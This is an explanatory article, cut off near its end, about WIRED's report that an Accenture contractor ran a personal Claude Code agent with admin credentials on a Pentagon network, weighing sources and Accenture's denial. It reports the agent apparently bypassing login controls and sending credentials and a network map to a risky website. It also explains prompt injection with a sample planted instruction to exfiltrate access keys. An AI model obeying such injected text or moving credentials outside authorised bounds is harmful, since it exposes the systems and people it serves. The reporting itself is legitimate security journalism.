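# Accenture's denial of WIRED's report on a Claude Code agent inside a Pentagon network

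## The company, the network and the AI agent in the dispute

On 29 October 2026, the magazine WIRED reported that a contractor working for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a Pentagon computer system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Citing unnamed sources, WIRED wrote that the agent ran on a Pentagon network for two months and appears to have sent login credentials and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture told WIRED that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. The Pentagon declined to comment on the status of its systems.

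*Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), from the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, is the fullest retelling of WIRED's article. In it, "the Pentagon" means the US Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since 2025, and "the contractor" means the unnamed person at the centre of the story. Accenture is itself a contractor in government purchasing terms, which makes some of the coverage harder to follow.

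### Accenture's work for the government

Accenture sells consulting and technology services to companies and governments. It has a separate subsidiary for US federal work, Accenture Federal Services, based in Arlington, Virginia, the same county as the Pentagon. Accenture Federal Services (2021) claimed to have served every cabinet-level department when it announced a $729 million, six-year Army contract for enterprise resource planning, the software large organisations use to track money and supplies. Accenture (2023) described work closer to military operations, helping the Air Force test ways to use intelligence data from existing sensors and cameras to defend its bases against threats ranging from small drones to hypersonic missiles. Bot Mutiny names only "Accenture" as the contractor's employer, so it is unclear whether the person worked for the subsidiary.

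WIRED took its contract figures from USAspending.gov, the government's public record of its spending. According to Bot Mutiny, those figures show that Accenture holds more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, of which nearly $605 million, or about 17 percent, is with the Pentagon. These are totals for contracts the company holds, not a year's income, and they don't identify the contract under which the contractor worked. With this much government business at stake, Accenture has a reason to deny an embarrassing incident, but also a reason to investigate one properly.

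WIRED also mentioned a separate case from early October 2026. Citing Reuters, it reported that the FBI had found that an Accenture contractor had failed to patch a vulnerability, letting the hacking group ShinyHunters access details of thousands of FBI employees. The FBI removed the contractor. The case explains some of the attention the Claude Code story received, but it is not evidence of what happened on the Pentagon's network.

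### NIPRNet and the information on it

The contractor's coding environment reportedly ran on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information. Staff and contractors use it for email and web browsing, according to *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (roughly, "US media expose Pentagon security accident"), a 2026 article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The network connects to the internet under heavy security. Traffic to the internet passes through controlled access points, according to *SBU IP*, an archived service description from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides the network.

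Secret and top-secret material travels on SIPRNet and JWICS, networks that are separate from NIPRNet and not connected to the internet. The levels in the table below follow DISA's *Network Services*, a list archived in 2012.

| Network | Full name | Data it carries | Internet connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIPRNet | Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network | Sensitive but unclassified | Yes, through controlled access points |
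| SIPRNet | Secret Internet Protocol Router Network | Secret | None |
| JWICS | Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System | Top secret, including intelligence open only to people cleared for that particular subject | None |

Claude Code depends on a model that runs on a provider's servers, so it needs a route to the internet. NIPRNet has one, unlike SIPRNet and JWICS, where a personal Claude Code account would have failed to connect.

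The system that the contractor reportedly connected is centralised, used by several intelligence agencies, and holds controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is government information that is not classified but is sensitive enough that officials must review it before release. WIRED's examples, as Bot Mutiny relays them, are information about critical infrastructure, nuclear submarine propulsion, and vulnerabilities to chemical and biological terrorism. *Один сотрудник, один агент, 2 месяца и административные права* ("One employee, one agent, 2 months and administrative rights"; Antipov, 2026), published by the Russian site SecurityLab, gives a similar list that includes documents on military equipment and hazardous substances. These are examples of what CUI can include. Neither outlet gives an inventory of this system, so their reports do not establish that it held documents about submarine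 reactors.

### What a coding agent does with a task

A coding agent such as Claude Code carries out actions on a computer, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. The agent consists of a program on the user's machine and a large language model on the provider's servers. The program can open files and run commands, which the model cannot do directly because it only receives and returns text.

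Suppose a developer types a request to put a new piece of code on a cloud server, which is close to the work that WIRED's source describes. The steps go roughly like this:

1. The program sends the request to the model, together with a list of the tools it can operate, such as opening a file, running a command or fetching a web page.
2. The model returns a request to use one of those tools, for example to open the project's configuration file.
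3. The program opens the file and sends its contents to the model. If the file contains a password, the password goes along with the rest.
4. The model returns a command that would start the server. The program runs it on the developer's machine and sends back whatever the command prints, including any error message.
5. The two parts repeat this exchange, perhaps dozens of times, until the model returns a final answer instead of another tool request.

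By default, Claude Code pauses for the user's approval before it runs most commands. Users can relax those settings, and might do so to let a long job finish unattended. Bot Mutiny doesn't report which settings the contractor used.

The agent works with whatever access its user gives it. If a developer gives it a login with administrative rights, every command it runs can use those rights, and the server may have no easy way to distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's. WIRED's source alleges that the agent was given such a login.

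Text also leaves the user's machine during ordinary use, because the model runs elsewhere. With a personal account, the files and command outputs in steps 3 and 4 go to the provider. So if the contractor did use a personal Claude Code account on NIPRNet, some text from that environment almost certainly reached Anthropic's servers. WIRED's sources stress a different transfer, to an outside website. An agent can make such a transfer when it uses an outside tool to look up documentation, download a software package, or pass data to an online service that does part of the job. 凤凰网 reports that the apparent transfer happened while the agent was connecting to outside tools.

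Credentials and a network map reportedly went to the website. Credentials are login details, such as passwords and access keys, that let a person or program into a system. A network map describes which systems a network contains and how they connect. It can be as simple as a text file of server names and addresses, and an agent that sets up cloud servers needs some of this information to do its job.

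According to WIRED, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified the outside website as high risk because of a flaw that could let hackers use a technique like prompt injection on a coding agent. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI agent reads so that the agent follows them. For instance, an attacker could plant an instruction on a web page for any visiting agent to copy its access keys and send them to a given address. This works because the model receives the developer's request and the page's contents in the same stream of text and can fail to keep them apart. Models have become better at ignoring such instructions, but they don't do so reliably.

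### Personal and approved accounts

An individual opens a personal account on the provider's public terms, while an approved account comes through an employer or agency that has its own contract with the provider. Both accounts may well use the same model, but they differ in who controls its use. With an approved account, the organisation can negotiate how long the provider keeps its data, decide which tools the agent may use, keep logs, and cut off access when someone changes jobs. With a personal account, it can do little of this and may not know the account exists.

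At least some Accenture developers had access to Claude Code through the company. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that a partnership with Accenture would make the agent available to tens of thousands of the firm's developers, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. It is unclear whether the contractor was among them.

A company account would not have settled the matter, because a tool used on somebody else's network also needs the owner's approval. The Pentagon had moved away from such approval by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that covers the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed the designation in March 2026 in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

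Permission to use an AI tool is separate from permission to put a given document into it. According to Gadget Review's *U.S. Acting Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files to ChatGPT*, Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, put contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT. His department had its own tool, DHSChat, and blocked ChatGPT for other employees, but the agency's chief information officer had granted Gottumukkala an exception at his request. The uploads still set off several automated security warnings. One important difference from the contractor's case is that Gottumukkala pasted documents into a chatbot, while WIRED reports that the contractor gave an agent a working login.

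### The order of publication

WIRED published its article, by the reporter Vittoria Elliott, on Thursday 29 October. 凤凰网 had a long summary up at 6:44 the next morning in Beijing, when it was still the evening of the 29th in Washington. Bot Mutiny and the trade site TechRadar followed on 30 October, TechRadar with *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* (Collins, 2026). The technology site The Next Web published *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) on 31 October. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) appeared on 1 November, and Antipov's article on 2 November.

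Coverage from half a dozen outlets in three languages is better counted as one source than as corroboration, because the later reports retell WIRED's. Constantin stated that The Next Web had not independently verified the story. WIRED wrote that the agent "appears" to have sent the data. TechRadar's headline dropped that caution and said data went to a high-risk website, while IBTimes UK used "allegedly" in its headline and "appears" in the line below.

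Accenture's denial also came through WIRED, which included a spokesperson's response in its original article. Bot Mutiny and Constantin both say the spokesperson was speaking to WIRED. 凤凰网 and Antipov are less specific, saying that the company rejected the allegations, so their readers could easily mistake the denial for a public statement or a later rebuttal. Searches turn up no statement published by Accenture itself, but one may exist, because search indexes can be months out of date.

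## What WIRED's sources say happened

According to WIRED's sources, a contractor connected Claude Code to have the agent write code and deploy it, meaning install it where it will run. The sources don't accuse the contractor of spying, and the events they describe could have happened without the agent malfunctioning.

### The sequence of events

The sources told WIRED that the incident happened earlier in 2026. The contractor had access to a coding environment on NIPRNet, apparently part of the centralised system that several intelligence agencies share. After connecting the personal account, the contractor gave the agent their login credentials so that it could write code and start cloud servers automatically.

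With those credentials the agent gained administrative access, which typically allows a user to create servers, change settings and open the system to other accounts. The agent could also bypass the security controls of the normal login process. Pentagon staff and contractors usually prove their identity with a smart card and a PIN, but a program that already has a valid password or access key can sometimes connect without that check. This is one plausible explanation of the claim, but it isn't clear from the coverage which controls the agent bypassed.

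The agent then wrote code and saved it into the system on the contractor's behalf. *An Accenture Contractor Reportedly Let a Personal Claude Agent Loose*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Cyberpresso, adds that the agent committed the code under the contractor's identity. A commit is a saved set of changes labeled with its author's name, so colleagues checking the project's history would probably have seen the contractor's name on the agent's work. That might help explain why the arrangement lasted so long.

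The agent also needed the internet for its tasks. While online, it appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to the outside website.

After two months, somebody identified the agent and closed the weakness. According to the sources, Accenture's staff did not treat the matter as severe or urgent, and the company did not at first tell the government, although WIRED cites a federal rule that requires a report within 72 hours. None of the outlets mentions whether Accenture told the government later.

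The account as a whole is plausible, since developers often give coding agents working logins and agents often fetch things from the internet. 凤凰网 reports that Matt Triner, founder of the IT consulting company Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that government contractors are under pressure to deliver faster and more cheaply, and risk losing contracts if they admit to an incident. Those pressures could explain why a contractor would use an agent and why a company would keep quiet about an incident, but they don't show that either happened here.

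### Who vouches for each claim

WIRED attributes some of these claims to one source and others to several, and it states the rest without attribution. Bot Mutiny and Constantin report the attributions most carefully. 凤凰网 is less useful for counting sources because its term, 知情人士 ("people in the know"), can mean one person or several.

| Claim | Who vouches for it | Relayed by |
| --- | --- | --- |
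| The incident happened earlier in 2026 | Several sources | Bot Mutiny |
| The contractor connected the system to a personal Claude Code account | Several sources | Bot Mutiny, Cyberpresso |
| The contractor gave the agent credentials, which brought administrative access and a way around login controls | One source | Bot Mutiny, Constantin |
| The agent saved code into the system for the contractor | No separate attribution | Bot Mutiny, Constantin |
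| The agent appears to have sent credentials, passwords and a network map to the outside website | WIRED in its own voice, with a hedge | Bot Mutiny |
| The agent ran for two months before its discovery | WIRED in its own voice | Bot Mutiny |
| Accenture's staff did not treat the matter as severe or urgent | Several sources | Cyberpresso |
| Accenture did not at first tell the government | Several sources | Bot Mutiny, Constantin |

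The most widely supported claims are that the contractor connected the account and that the company did not at first report it. The technical details have less support, with only one source for the handover of credentials and the administrative access. Those two details matter a great deal because an agent without the credentials and access could have done far less on the network.

A claim that WIRED states without attribution is not necessarily stronger than one it attributes to a source. Reporters often name the source only in the first sentence of a passage, so the detail about saved code may come from the same person who described the credentials. WIRED may instead have left out the attribution because it had confirmed the detail with several people, and it's unclear from the retellings which explanation is right.

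The hedge on the transfer probably reflects weaker evidence. For example, a source might have known that the agent contacted the website, without having seen what it sent. Antipov attributes the claim of a transfer to the sources, whereas Bot Mutiny presents "appears" as WIRED's own wording. According to 凤凰网, one source also told WIRED that it was unclear what happened to the information after the agent sent it, including whether the website still holds it.

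### What the unnamed sources can establish

WIRED referred to "sources", so it had at least two, but the retellings give no total. They describe one as a person aware of the incident who asked for anonymity because they were not authorised to speak to the press. This suggests the person works for an organisation with rules about press contact, perhaps Accenture, the Pentagon or another company on the project. "Aware of" could describe a colleague who watched the contractor work, an investigator who read the logs, or a manager who heard about the incident in a meeting. It is unclear whether the same source described the handover of credentials.

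Cyberpresso quotes that source criticising a "cavalier attitude" at a time when the United States is in conflict with Iran. The criticism gives little reason to doubt the basic facts, since people seldom risk their jobs to tell a reporter about something that doesn't bother them. But the claim that staff did not treat the matter as urgent needs more care, because it depends partly on how worried the source thought staff should be. A colleague who thought the danger was small might have called the same response proportionate.

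A well-placed witness's account is good evidence of what people did and said, but usually weaker evidence of what a computer did. A coworker could know that the contractor used Claude Code with a work login from seeing it or hearing the contractor admit it. But somebody has to examine network logs or a record of the agent's session to know what the agent sent to a website. A source who heard about the result second-hand could easily report an investigator's suspicion as a finding.

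The claim about reporting has a different weakness, which is that an Accenture insider could know that their own team told nobody in the government, yet be unaware of a report from the company's lawyers or senior managers. An official in the office that receives such reports would be a better witness, but it's unclear from the coverage whether WIRED spoke to one. Having several sources helps here only if they learned of the events separately, since two people who read the same internal email could both repeat its errors.

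WIRED evidently knows the outside website's name, which it withheld to avoid exposing the system further, and it pointed to an earlier US government warning about the site. This counts in WIRED's favour, because a vague rumour about an AI agent would not usually include a specific website. WIRED also knows who its sources are and, unlike its readers, can press them on how they know what they say.

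The public reports contain no log, internal email or incident record, and no mention of WIRED having seen one. WIRED quoted two named experts, Triner and Jake Williams, on what an incident like this could mean. Williams is a former National Security Agency hacker who teaches at the security advisory firm IANS. Nothing in the coverage suggests that either expert had first-hand knowledge of the alleged incident, so naming them does not make the factual claims more credible.

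### What the account leaves out

The sources placed the incident "earlier this year", but the coverage doesn't say in which month the agent's run started or ended, so it is unclear whether the agent was running before or after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. WIRED reported that Pentagon staff were barred from using Claude when it published its article, which doesn't establish that the ban was in force during the run. 凤凰网's headline obscures this uncertainty by describing a banned AI running inside a US military network for two months.

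How much the agent did in those two months is also unclear. Claude Code works on tasks that a user gives it, so "ran for two months" could mean that the agent worked nearly all day or that the contractor used it for an hour a week.

WIRED's account, as other outlets relay it, doesn't name the system, the project or the intelligence agencies that use it. So outsiders can't match the incident to a contract in government spending records or ask the responsible office about it.

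The contractor's exact employment status is also unclear. Bot Mutiny describes a contractor employed by Accenture, while Cyberpresso switches between "contractor" and "employee". An Accenture employee could fit both descriptions, since Accenture is itself a government contractor. The person could also be a freelancer or work for a smaller firm that Accenture hired. Their employment status would affect who trained and supervised them, and whose rules on AI tools they had agreed to follow.

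The coverage also leaves out who discovered the agent. Bot Mutiny says only that it ran for two months "before it was identified and the vulnerability patched". Accenture's staff or the Pentagon's network defenders might have noticed it. If the Pentagon found it, part of the government knew from the start, and the claim that Accenture did not at first tell the government would matter less. The sources' complaint fits better if Accenture found it, but that is only an inference. "Patched" is also vague, since it normally means repairing a flaw in software but here could mean only cancelling a password and disconnecting the account.

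The reports also don't cover what happened to the contractor, including whether they lost their job or access to the system. There is no comment from the contractor, who reportedly made the setup, so the public doesn't have their explanation of it.

The outlets disagree about the kind of environment the agent worked in. Bot Mutiny and 凤凰网 call it a coding environment, where developers write and test software. IBTimes UK calls it a "production environment", which normally means the live system that people depend on. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 also calls it that in *埃森哲承包商涉國防部資安漏洞 個人AI工具傳敏感資料* (2026) (roughly, "Accenture contractor implicated in defence department security lapse; personal AI tool sent sensitive data"). An agent with administrative rights in production could disrupt working services or reach real records, whereas a well-separated coding environment might hold only test data.

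"Coding environment" is probably closer to WIRED's wording, because both outlets that use it published within a day of WIRED's report and follow it closely. The "production" wording appeared in IBTimes UK on the evening of 1 November, London time, and in 商傳媒 less than three hours later. 商傳媒 says it compiled its article from foreign reports, so the two articles may share a source. The terms could also describe parts of one system, since the agent reportedly both wrote and deployed code. The later wording is not evidence that the agent reached a live service.

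### How later coverage restated the story

None of the later reports cites a new witness, document or official. They use the statements that Accenture and the Pentagon gave WIRED, and the same two experts. Schock (2026), in *Claude-Agent im Pentagon-Netz*, looked for independent confirmation and found none. That article is a weak source because it is an AI-assisted text on a German smart-home site and appeared the morning after WIRED's, when there had been little time to confirm the story. But its finding is consistent with Constantin's statement a day later that The Next Web had not verified the story.

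Some of these reports are more than one step from the original. Schock worked from an article on the German technology site Golem.de, which relied on WIRED. InternetUA's *Claude з правами адміна* (2026) ("Claude with admin rights"), from a Ukrainian technology site, relays a report from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which cites WIRED. At each step, a writer may shorten a sentence and lose the hedge in it.

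Outlets most often dropped the word "appears". Collins left it out of TechRadar's headline, and InternetUA left it out of its article, where a passage in bold states that the AI sent login details, passwords and a detailed map to a risky website. WIRED's account, as the more careful outlets relay it, doesn't mention how detailed the map was. 凤凰网 refers only to information about the network's structure, which could be much less than a full map. InternetUA also calls the credentials "stolen", although no source has alleged theft. The Ukrainian site KV's *ИИ-агент получил права администратора в сети Пентагона* ("AI agent gained administrator rights in the Pentagon's network") repeats the claim of a detailed map as fact. A second title on the same page claims that the contractor gave the AI access to secret data, although the article correctly places the incident on an unclassified network.

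Even careful outlets wrote firmer headings than their evidence allowed. Constantin attributes each claim in the text, and the page's headline ends with "WIRED reports". But the shorter headline for shared links has no attribution, and a subheading refers to "A breach that was not reported", which presents both the breach and the lack of a report as fact. People who skim the page or see only the link on social media therefore get a more certain account than those who read the full text.

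A few writers added cautions instead. Cyberpresso noted that the cause of the apparent transfer is unclear and that there is no indication of hackers entering a classified system. 商傳媒 kept "appears" in its text, though not in its headline, and noted that nobody has confirmed a link between this contractor and the one in the FBI case. These cautions are useful, but they too rest on WIRED's reporting and not on new inquiries. 商傳媒 also misdated the FBI case to October 2025, a year earlier than the date given by Bot Mutiny and Cyberpresso.

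## What Accenture denied and what it left unanswered

In a three-sentence denial, an Accenture spokesperson told WIRED that the company takes all concerns seriously, that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that Accenture "fully complied with our legal and contractual obligations". According to Bot Mutiny, when WIRED pressed for more, Accenture did not say who had conducted the investigation and did not dispute that something that could be called an incident had occurred.

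These answers leave room for very different versions of events, from a false rumour to a real leak that Accenture believes it handled correctly.

### The statement, claim by claim

"We take all concerns seriously" is a stock phrase that nobody could check. Companies often use "concerns" for complaints from their own staff, so the word may be a sign that someone inside Accenture had complained before WIRED got in touch. It's a weak sign, though, because press offices use the same phrase about complaints from anyone.

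The claim that the allegations lacked merit depends on what "these allegations" were. Reporters normally send a company a summary of what they plan to publish, and the public hasn't seen what WIRED sent. Suppose WIRED asked about a map of NIPRNet, and the investigators found that the agent had sent out a few server names. The investigators could honestly reject the allegation as WIRED had put it, even though something sensitive had left the network.

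"Without merit" is also a legal phrase. A claim can lack merit because the facts are wrong, or because the facts are right but don't amount to a breach of any duty. Accenture has used the phrase without denying the underlying event. In 2019, Marriott customers filed a lawsuit that accuses Accenture of negligence over unauthorised access to the reservations database of Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott had bought and to which Accenture provided IT services. In its quarterly report to investors for the period ending 31 May, Accenture (2026) called the lawsuit "without merit" while describing the event as a data security incident.

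That precedent is useful, but the phrase fits a lawsuit naturally because a lawsuit is a claim about liability. WIRED's allegations were mostly about events. When a company says an allegation about an event has no merit, most people will take it to mean that the event didn't happen.

The past tense "investigated" implies that the inquiry ended before WIRED published. Investigators may have had months if it began soon after the incident, which the sources place earlier in 2026, but only days if Accenture ordered it after hearing from WIRED. In that case, "thoroughly" would be hard to believe. None of the retellings gives a date for the inquiry.

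Accenture's claim that it complied with its legal and contractual obligations concerns its own conduct. A contractor can break a rule while the company meets its duties, for instance if the company trained its staff, banned personal AI accounts and cut off access as soon as it found one. As far as the retellings show, Accenture didn't tell WIRED that it had reported the matter to the government. "Complied" could mean that it reported on time or that it decided no report was required. Whether that decision would have been correct depends on the contract's reporting rules.

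### Three readings of the denial

The most natural reading of the denial is that nobody connected a personal Claude Code account to the Pentagon system. For that to be true, several of WIRED's sources would have to be wrong about the best-supported part of their account, which could happen if they had all heard the same mistaken rumour.

Accenture's failure to dispute an incident counts against this reading, because a company that knew nothing had happened could easily have said so. But spokespeople often just repeat an approved text, in which case "did not dispute" means only that a question went unanswered. Bot Mutiny's wording, "what could be characterized as an incident", is also broad enough to cover a false alarm. InternetUA shortens it, reporting that the company did not deny the fact of the incident itself, which sounds much closer to an admission. 凤凰网, Cyberpresso and Antipov omit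 this follow-up and mention only that Accenture didn't identify the investigator, so their readers miss the main reason in Accenture's own answers to suspect that something happened.

An incident may have occurred, but not as reported. The contractor might have used Claude Code for an afternoon rather than two months, or on a test server with no real data. The agent might have contacted the outside website without sending it any credentials. Any of these would fit both Accenture's denial and its failure to dispute that an incident occurred.

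The denial is consistent with almost anything, from a harmless experiment to a serious leak about which WIRED got one detail wrong. Accenture could have narrowed the possibilities with one sentence, such as "no credentials left the network". One innocent explanation for why it didn't is that correcting some details tends to confirm the others.

**Something happened, but it broke no rule.** On this reading, the events could be much as WIRED's sources describe them, while Accenture maintains that it met all its duties. This explains why the company added a separate sentence about compliance, and it matches how Accenture wrote about the Starwood lawsuit.

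It is also the hardest to reconcile with Accenture's wording. If the agent did send out Pentagon passwords, calling the allegations meritless would mislead nearly everyone who read the denial. Accenture would also need to explain how a working Pentagon login in a personal AI account was consistent with its contract. It could argue that the breach was the contractor's, not its own, but the sources also complained about how Accenture responded.

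Accenture might have withheld the investigator's name in any of these cases, so the omission doesn't help much in choosing between them. The company didn't dispute that there was an incident, which makes it somewhat less likely that nothing happened. The other two readings can both be true. For example, the contractor may have used the agent briefly, nothing sensitive may have reached the website, and Accenture may have reasonably concluded that it had nothing to report. That is probably the most charitable version that fits everything the company reportedly told WIRED.

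### How outlets paraphrased the denial

Several outlets replaced Accenture's words with shorter ones of their own, and the replacements don't mean the same thing.

| Who | Paraphrase | What a reader would probably conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constantin | Accenture "denied wrongdoing" | The events may have happened, but the company did nothing wrong |
| Cyberpresso | Accenture "rejects the account" | The events did not happen as described |
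| 凤凰网 | Accenture denies that the allegations hold up | The allegations are false or lack evidence |
| Antipov | An independent check found no violations | An outsider cleared the company of breaking rules |
| InternetUA | Accenture conducted an independent investigation and considers the accusations groundless | The company investigated itself |

"Denied wrongdoing" is the narrowest of these phrases, and it leaves out Accenture's challenge to the allegations themselves. Constantin quotes the spokesperson immediately afterwards, so readers can see the difference. "Rejects the account" is closer to the ordinary meaning of the denial, but it doesn't show that Accenture may accept part of the story.

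Accenture said the investigation had found that the allegations lacked merit, but it did not attribute its claim of legal compliance to the investigation. Antipov's Russian version merges the two statements, so the investigators appear to have ruled on violations. They may have done so, but the spokesperson didn't tell WIRED that. InternetUA names Accenture as the investigator, although the company hadn't disclosed who investigated. That error may have come from the news agency report that the site relayed.

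Cyberpresso also writes that Accenture's statement "disputes that picture", meaning the sources' picture of a slow response and no initial report to the government. This is a fair inference if WIRED had put those complaints to the company. But the spokesperson said nothing specific about urgency or reporting, and Accenture could claim compliance even if it had made no report. 凤凰网 is more careful and says only that the sources' claims and the company's response differ. TechRadar's headline for Collins's article doesn't mention the denial, and the line below it, "Stop giving AI agents your credentials", draws a lesson from the allegation as if it were established.

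### What an independent investigation could mean

Accenture's word "independently" could describe several kinds of inquiry, some much more reassuring than others. A company may call its internal audit team independent because the team reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Internal auditors know the company's systems and can start quickly, but a damaging finding could hurt their employer.

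A large company facing a serious allegation often hires a law firm to investigate. The lawyers interview staff, may bring in a forensic firm to examine logs, and report to the board or the company's chief lawyer. They have a professional reputation to protect, which is an advantage over an internal team. But Accenture would be their client, and would normally decide what they investigated and whether anyone outside saw the result. US law lets a client keep its communications with lawyers confidential, and a company can lose some of that protection by publishing the findings, so it may decide not to release even a report that clears it.

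A government body would be the most independent of Accenture. The Defense Criminal Investigative Service, for example, investigates fraud and other crimes that affect the Pentagon, and federal investigators can subpoena documents. If such a body had cleared Accenture, the company would have had a good reason to say so. It didn't, which suggests that somebody else did the work, unless officials had asked Accenture not to name them.

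What the investigator was asked to examine matters about as much as who employed them. If Accenture asked a lawyer whether it had breached its contract, the lawyer could answer "no" without establishing what the agent sent to the website. A forensic analyst with complete network logs might be able to determine what the agent sent but have no opinion on the contract. Accenture's sentence would be accurate in either case, as long as the investigator rejected the allegations as he or she understood them.

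### Two other cases involving Accenture

Two recent cases give limited evidence of how Accenture behaves when something goes wrong in its government work. They involve other people and systems, so they can't show what happened on NIPRNet.

The more recent one is the FBI breach that WIRED mentioned. Winter and Satter (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*, that the FBI removed the contractor on 5 October. The breach exposed street addresses of human intelligence operatives, descriptions of named employees' counterintelligence jobs, and medical and psychiatric records. Brett Leatherman, the FBI's cyber chief, confirmed that a contractor had failed to install a security patch "explicitly issued to secure the platform".

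Leatherman did not name the company. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that it was Accenture and that the platform was PeopleSoft, Oracle's software for managing staff records. Bot Mutiny's retelling of WIRED's report says the FBI itself found fault with an Accenture contractor, which merges what was officially confirmed with the company name that came from the sources.

Accenture told Reuters that it was "proud to support the mission of the FBI" and would continue to do so, but it didn't answer questions about the contractor or the missed patch. The company faced two embarrassing stories about contractors in one month and openly denied only the Claude Code one. This is some evidence that Accenture doesn't deny such stories automatically, which gives its denial a little more weight. But the FBI had already confirmed the missed patch on the record, so Accenture had less to deny in that story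 than in the Claude Code one, where the Pentagon has confirmed nothing.

In the older case, a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a Virginia-based contractor, on 9 December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). Prosecutors allege that between March 2020 and at least November 2021 she misled the Army and other customers about the security controls of a cloud platform. She faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. She is presumed innocent, and the announcement lists no charges against her employer.

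The department didn't name that employer. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) linked her to Accenture Federal Services, the company's federal arm, through what appeared to be her LinkedIn profile. Asked about the case, an Accenture spokesperson said the company had "proactively brought this matter to the government's attention following an internal review". Accenture's quarterly report supports this, stating that the Justice Department's civil and criminal investigation began after the federal arm made a voluntary disclosure. The report names no employee, but its description of the matter fits the indictment.

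The evidence for the disclosure comes from Accenture, since the U.S. Department of Justice did not say in its announcement who had reported the problem. The claim is probably true, because inventing a disclosure in a filing to investors would carry a serious legal risk. It counts against any suggestion that Accenture always hides its problems from the government.

The earlier case doesn't show that Accenture reports problems quickly. Washington Technology reports that an outside firm warned in June 2020 that the platform still lacked more than 100 security controls, and the indictment refers to repeated warnings from employees and consultants. Yet the alleged deception continued for more than a year. It is unclear when Accenture alerted the government, though the company mentioned the investigation in a 2023 financial filing. If Accenture disclosed that problem late, it could also have been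 slow to disclose this one, as WIRED's sources allege.

The indictment also alleges that Hillmer hid problems from outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during tests and demonstrations. If so, the assessors got a false picture despite being independent. An investigator looking into the Claude Code allegations could be misled in the same way if they relied on the project's own staff for logs and explanations. No source has alleged that this happened.

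### How much weight the denial deserves

Accenture is in a much better position than a reporter to find out what happened. It can interview the contractor, read internal messages, examine its own devices and ask the Pentagon for network records. It says that somebody investigated the allegations and rejected them. The people who disagree are anonymous, and WIRED itself hedged the claim that data left the network.

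There are also legitimate reasons for a short answer. Government contracts often restrict what a company may disclose about the systems it works on. Details that would help Accenture's case, such as which server the agent used or what the logs contain, might be sensitive. A convincing rebuttal would probably need such details, even though the sources can describe the alleged incident in general terms.

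The Pentagon may be able to check the denial against its own records, and Accenture has a lot to lose by telling the press something its customer knows to be false. The cloud case was also still open at the time of the May filing, and Accenture warned investors that it could lead to penalties, lost contracts, or suspension from government work. With that investigation pending, lawyers very likely reviewed what the spokesperson told WIRED. This makes an outright lie less likely, but it is weaker evidence against a statement carefully worded to be technically true, since lawyers are skilled at writing them.

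The main objection to Accenture's denial is that the company has an obvious commercial interest in denying the story and relies on an inquiry that nobody outside can test. Contract restrictions could explain why it published no technical findings. They explain less well why it hasn't said who investigated, since naming a law firm or an audit team would reveal little about a Pentagon network. Accenture may have had another reason, such as a policy of never discussing investigations, but as far as the coverage shows, it hasn't given one publicly.

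Accenture did not tell even WIRED who had investigated, so the reporter could not ask what evidence the investigator had seen. WIRED's sources are also anonymous, but WIRED can question them. The denial is a good reason not to treat the allegations as proven, but without the investigator's name or findings, it does little to show that they are false.

### Replies from the Pentagon and Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny, a Pentagon spokesperson told WIRED that the department doesn't discuss the state of its networks. It would have given the same answer whether the story was true or false. Confirming a leak could show anyone holding the credentials or the map that they were genuine. If officials denied false stories and stayed silent about true ones, people would soon read silence as confirmation. InternetUA writes that the Pentagon declined to comment on "the incident", which wrongly treats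 the incident as established.

For the same reason, the Pentagon's silence isn't a sign that it doubts Accenture's denial. The FBI was more open about its missed patch, but it had less to protect by staying quiet because the ShinyHunters hackers had already claimed that break-in.

Anthropic responded by directing WIRED to its usage policy. Bot Mutiny quotes two of the policy's prohibitions, one on interfering with "the operation of military bases and related infrastructure" and one on bypassing security controls "without authorization". The second is closer to what the sources describe, since they say the agent got around the normal login process. Nobody has alleged that the contractor meant to disrupt a base.

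The policy lists what users may not do, so it isn't evidence of what this contractor did. Anthropic might have better evidence, because any text that Claude Code sent to its servers could include a record of what the agent tried to send to the website. To look for that record, Anthropic would first need to know which account the contractor used, and it may no longer have the data. Anthropic also had reasons to say little. Companies don't usually discuss a customer's account with reporters, and Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over the supply-chain risk designation at the time.

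## Whether credentials and a network map left the network

WIRED reported that the agent sent credentials and a network map to the outside website. Of the claims in its account, this one matters most for security, but it is also one of the least certain. The disagreement over it involves four questions: whether the agent sent the data, whether the website kept it, whether anyone else obtained it, and whether they used it. Even if the agent did send the data, the rest doesn't necessarily follow, because a password can leave a network and sit unread in a log until its owner changes it.

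### The four questions

WIRED's hedged claim, as Bot Mutiny relays it, lists passwords separately from the contractor's login credentials. This may mean the agent sent some passwords that weren't the contractor's own, such as a database password it had found in a file. The coverage doesn't make clear whose passwords they were.

"A map of NIPRNet" is probably an overstatement. A login to one coding environment wouldn't normally reveal the layout of a network that serves the whole department, though an agent with administrative rights could easily have listed the servers around it.

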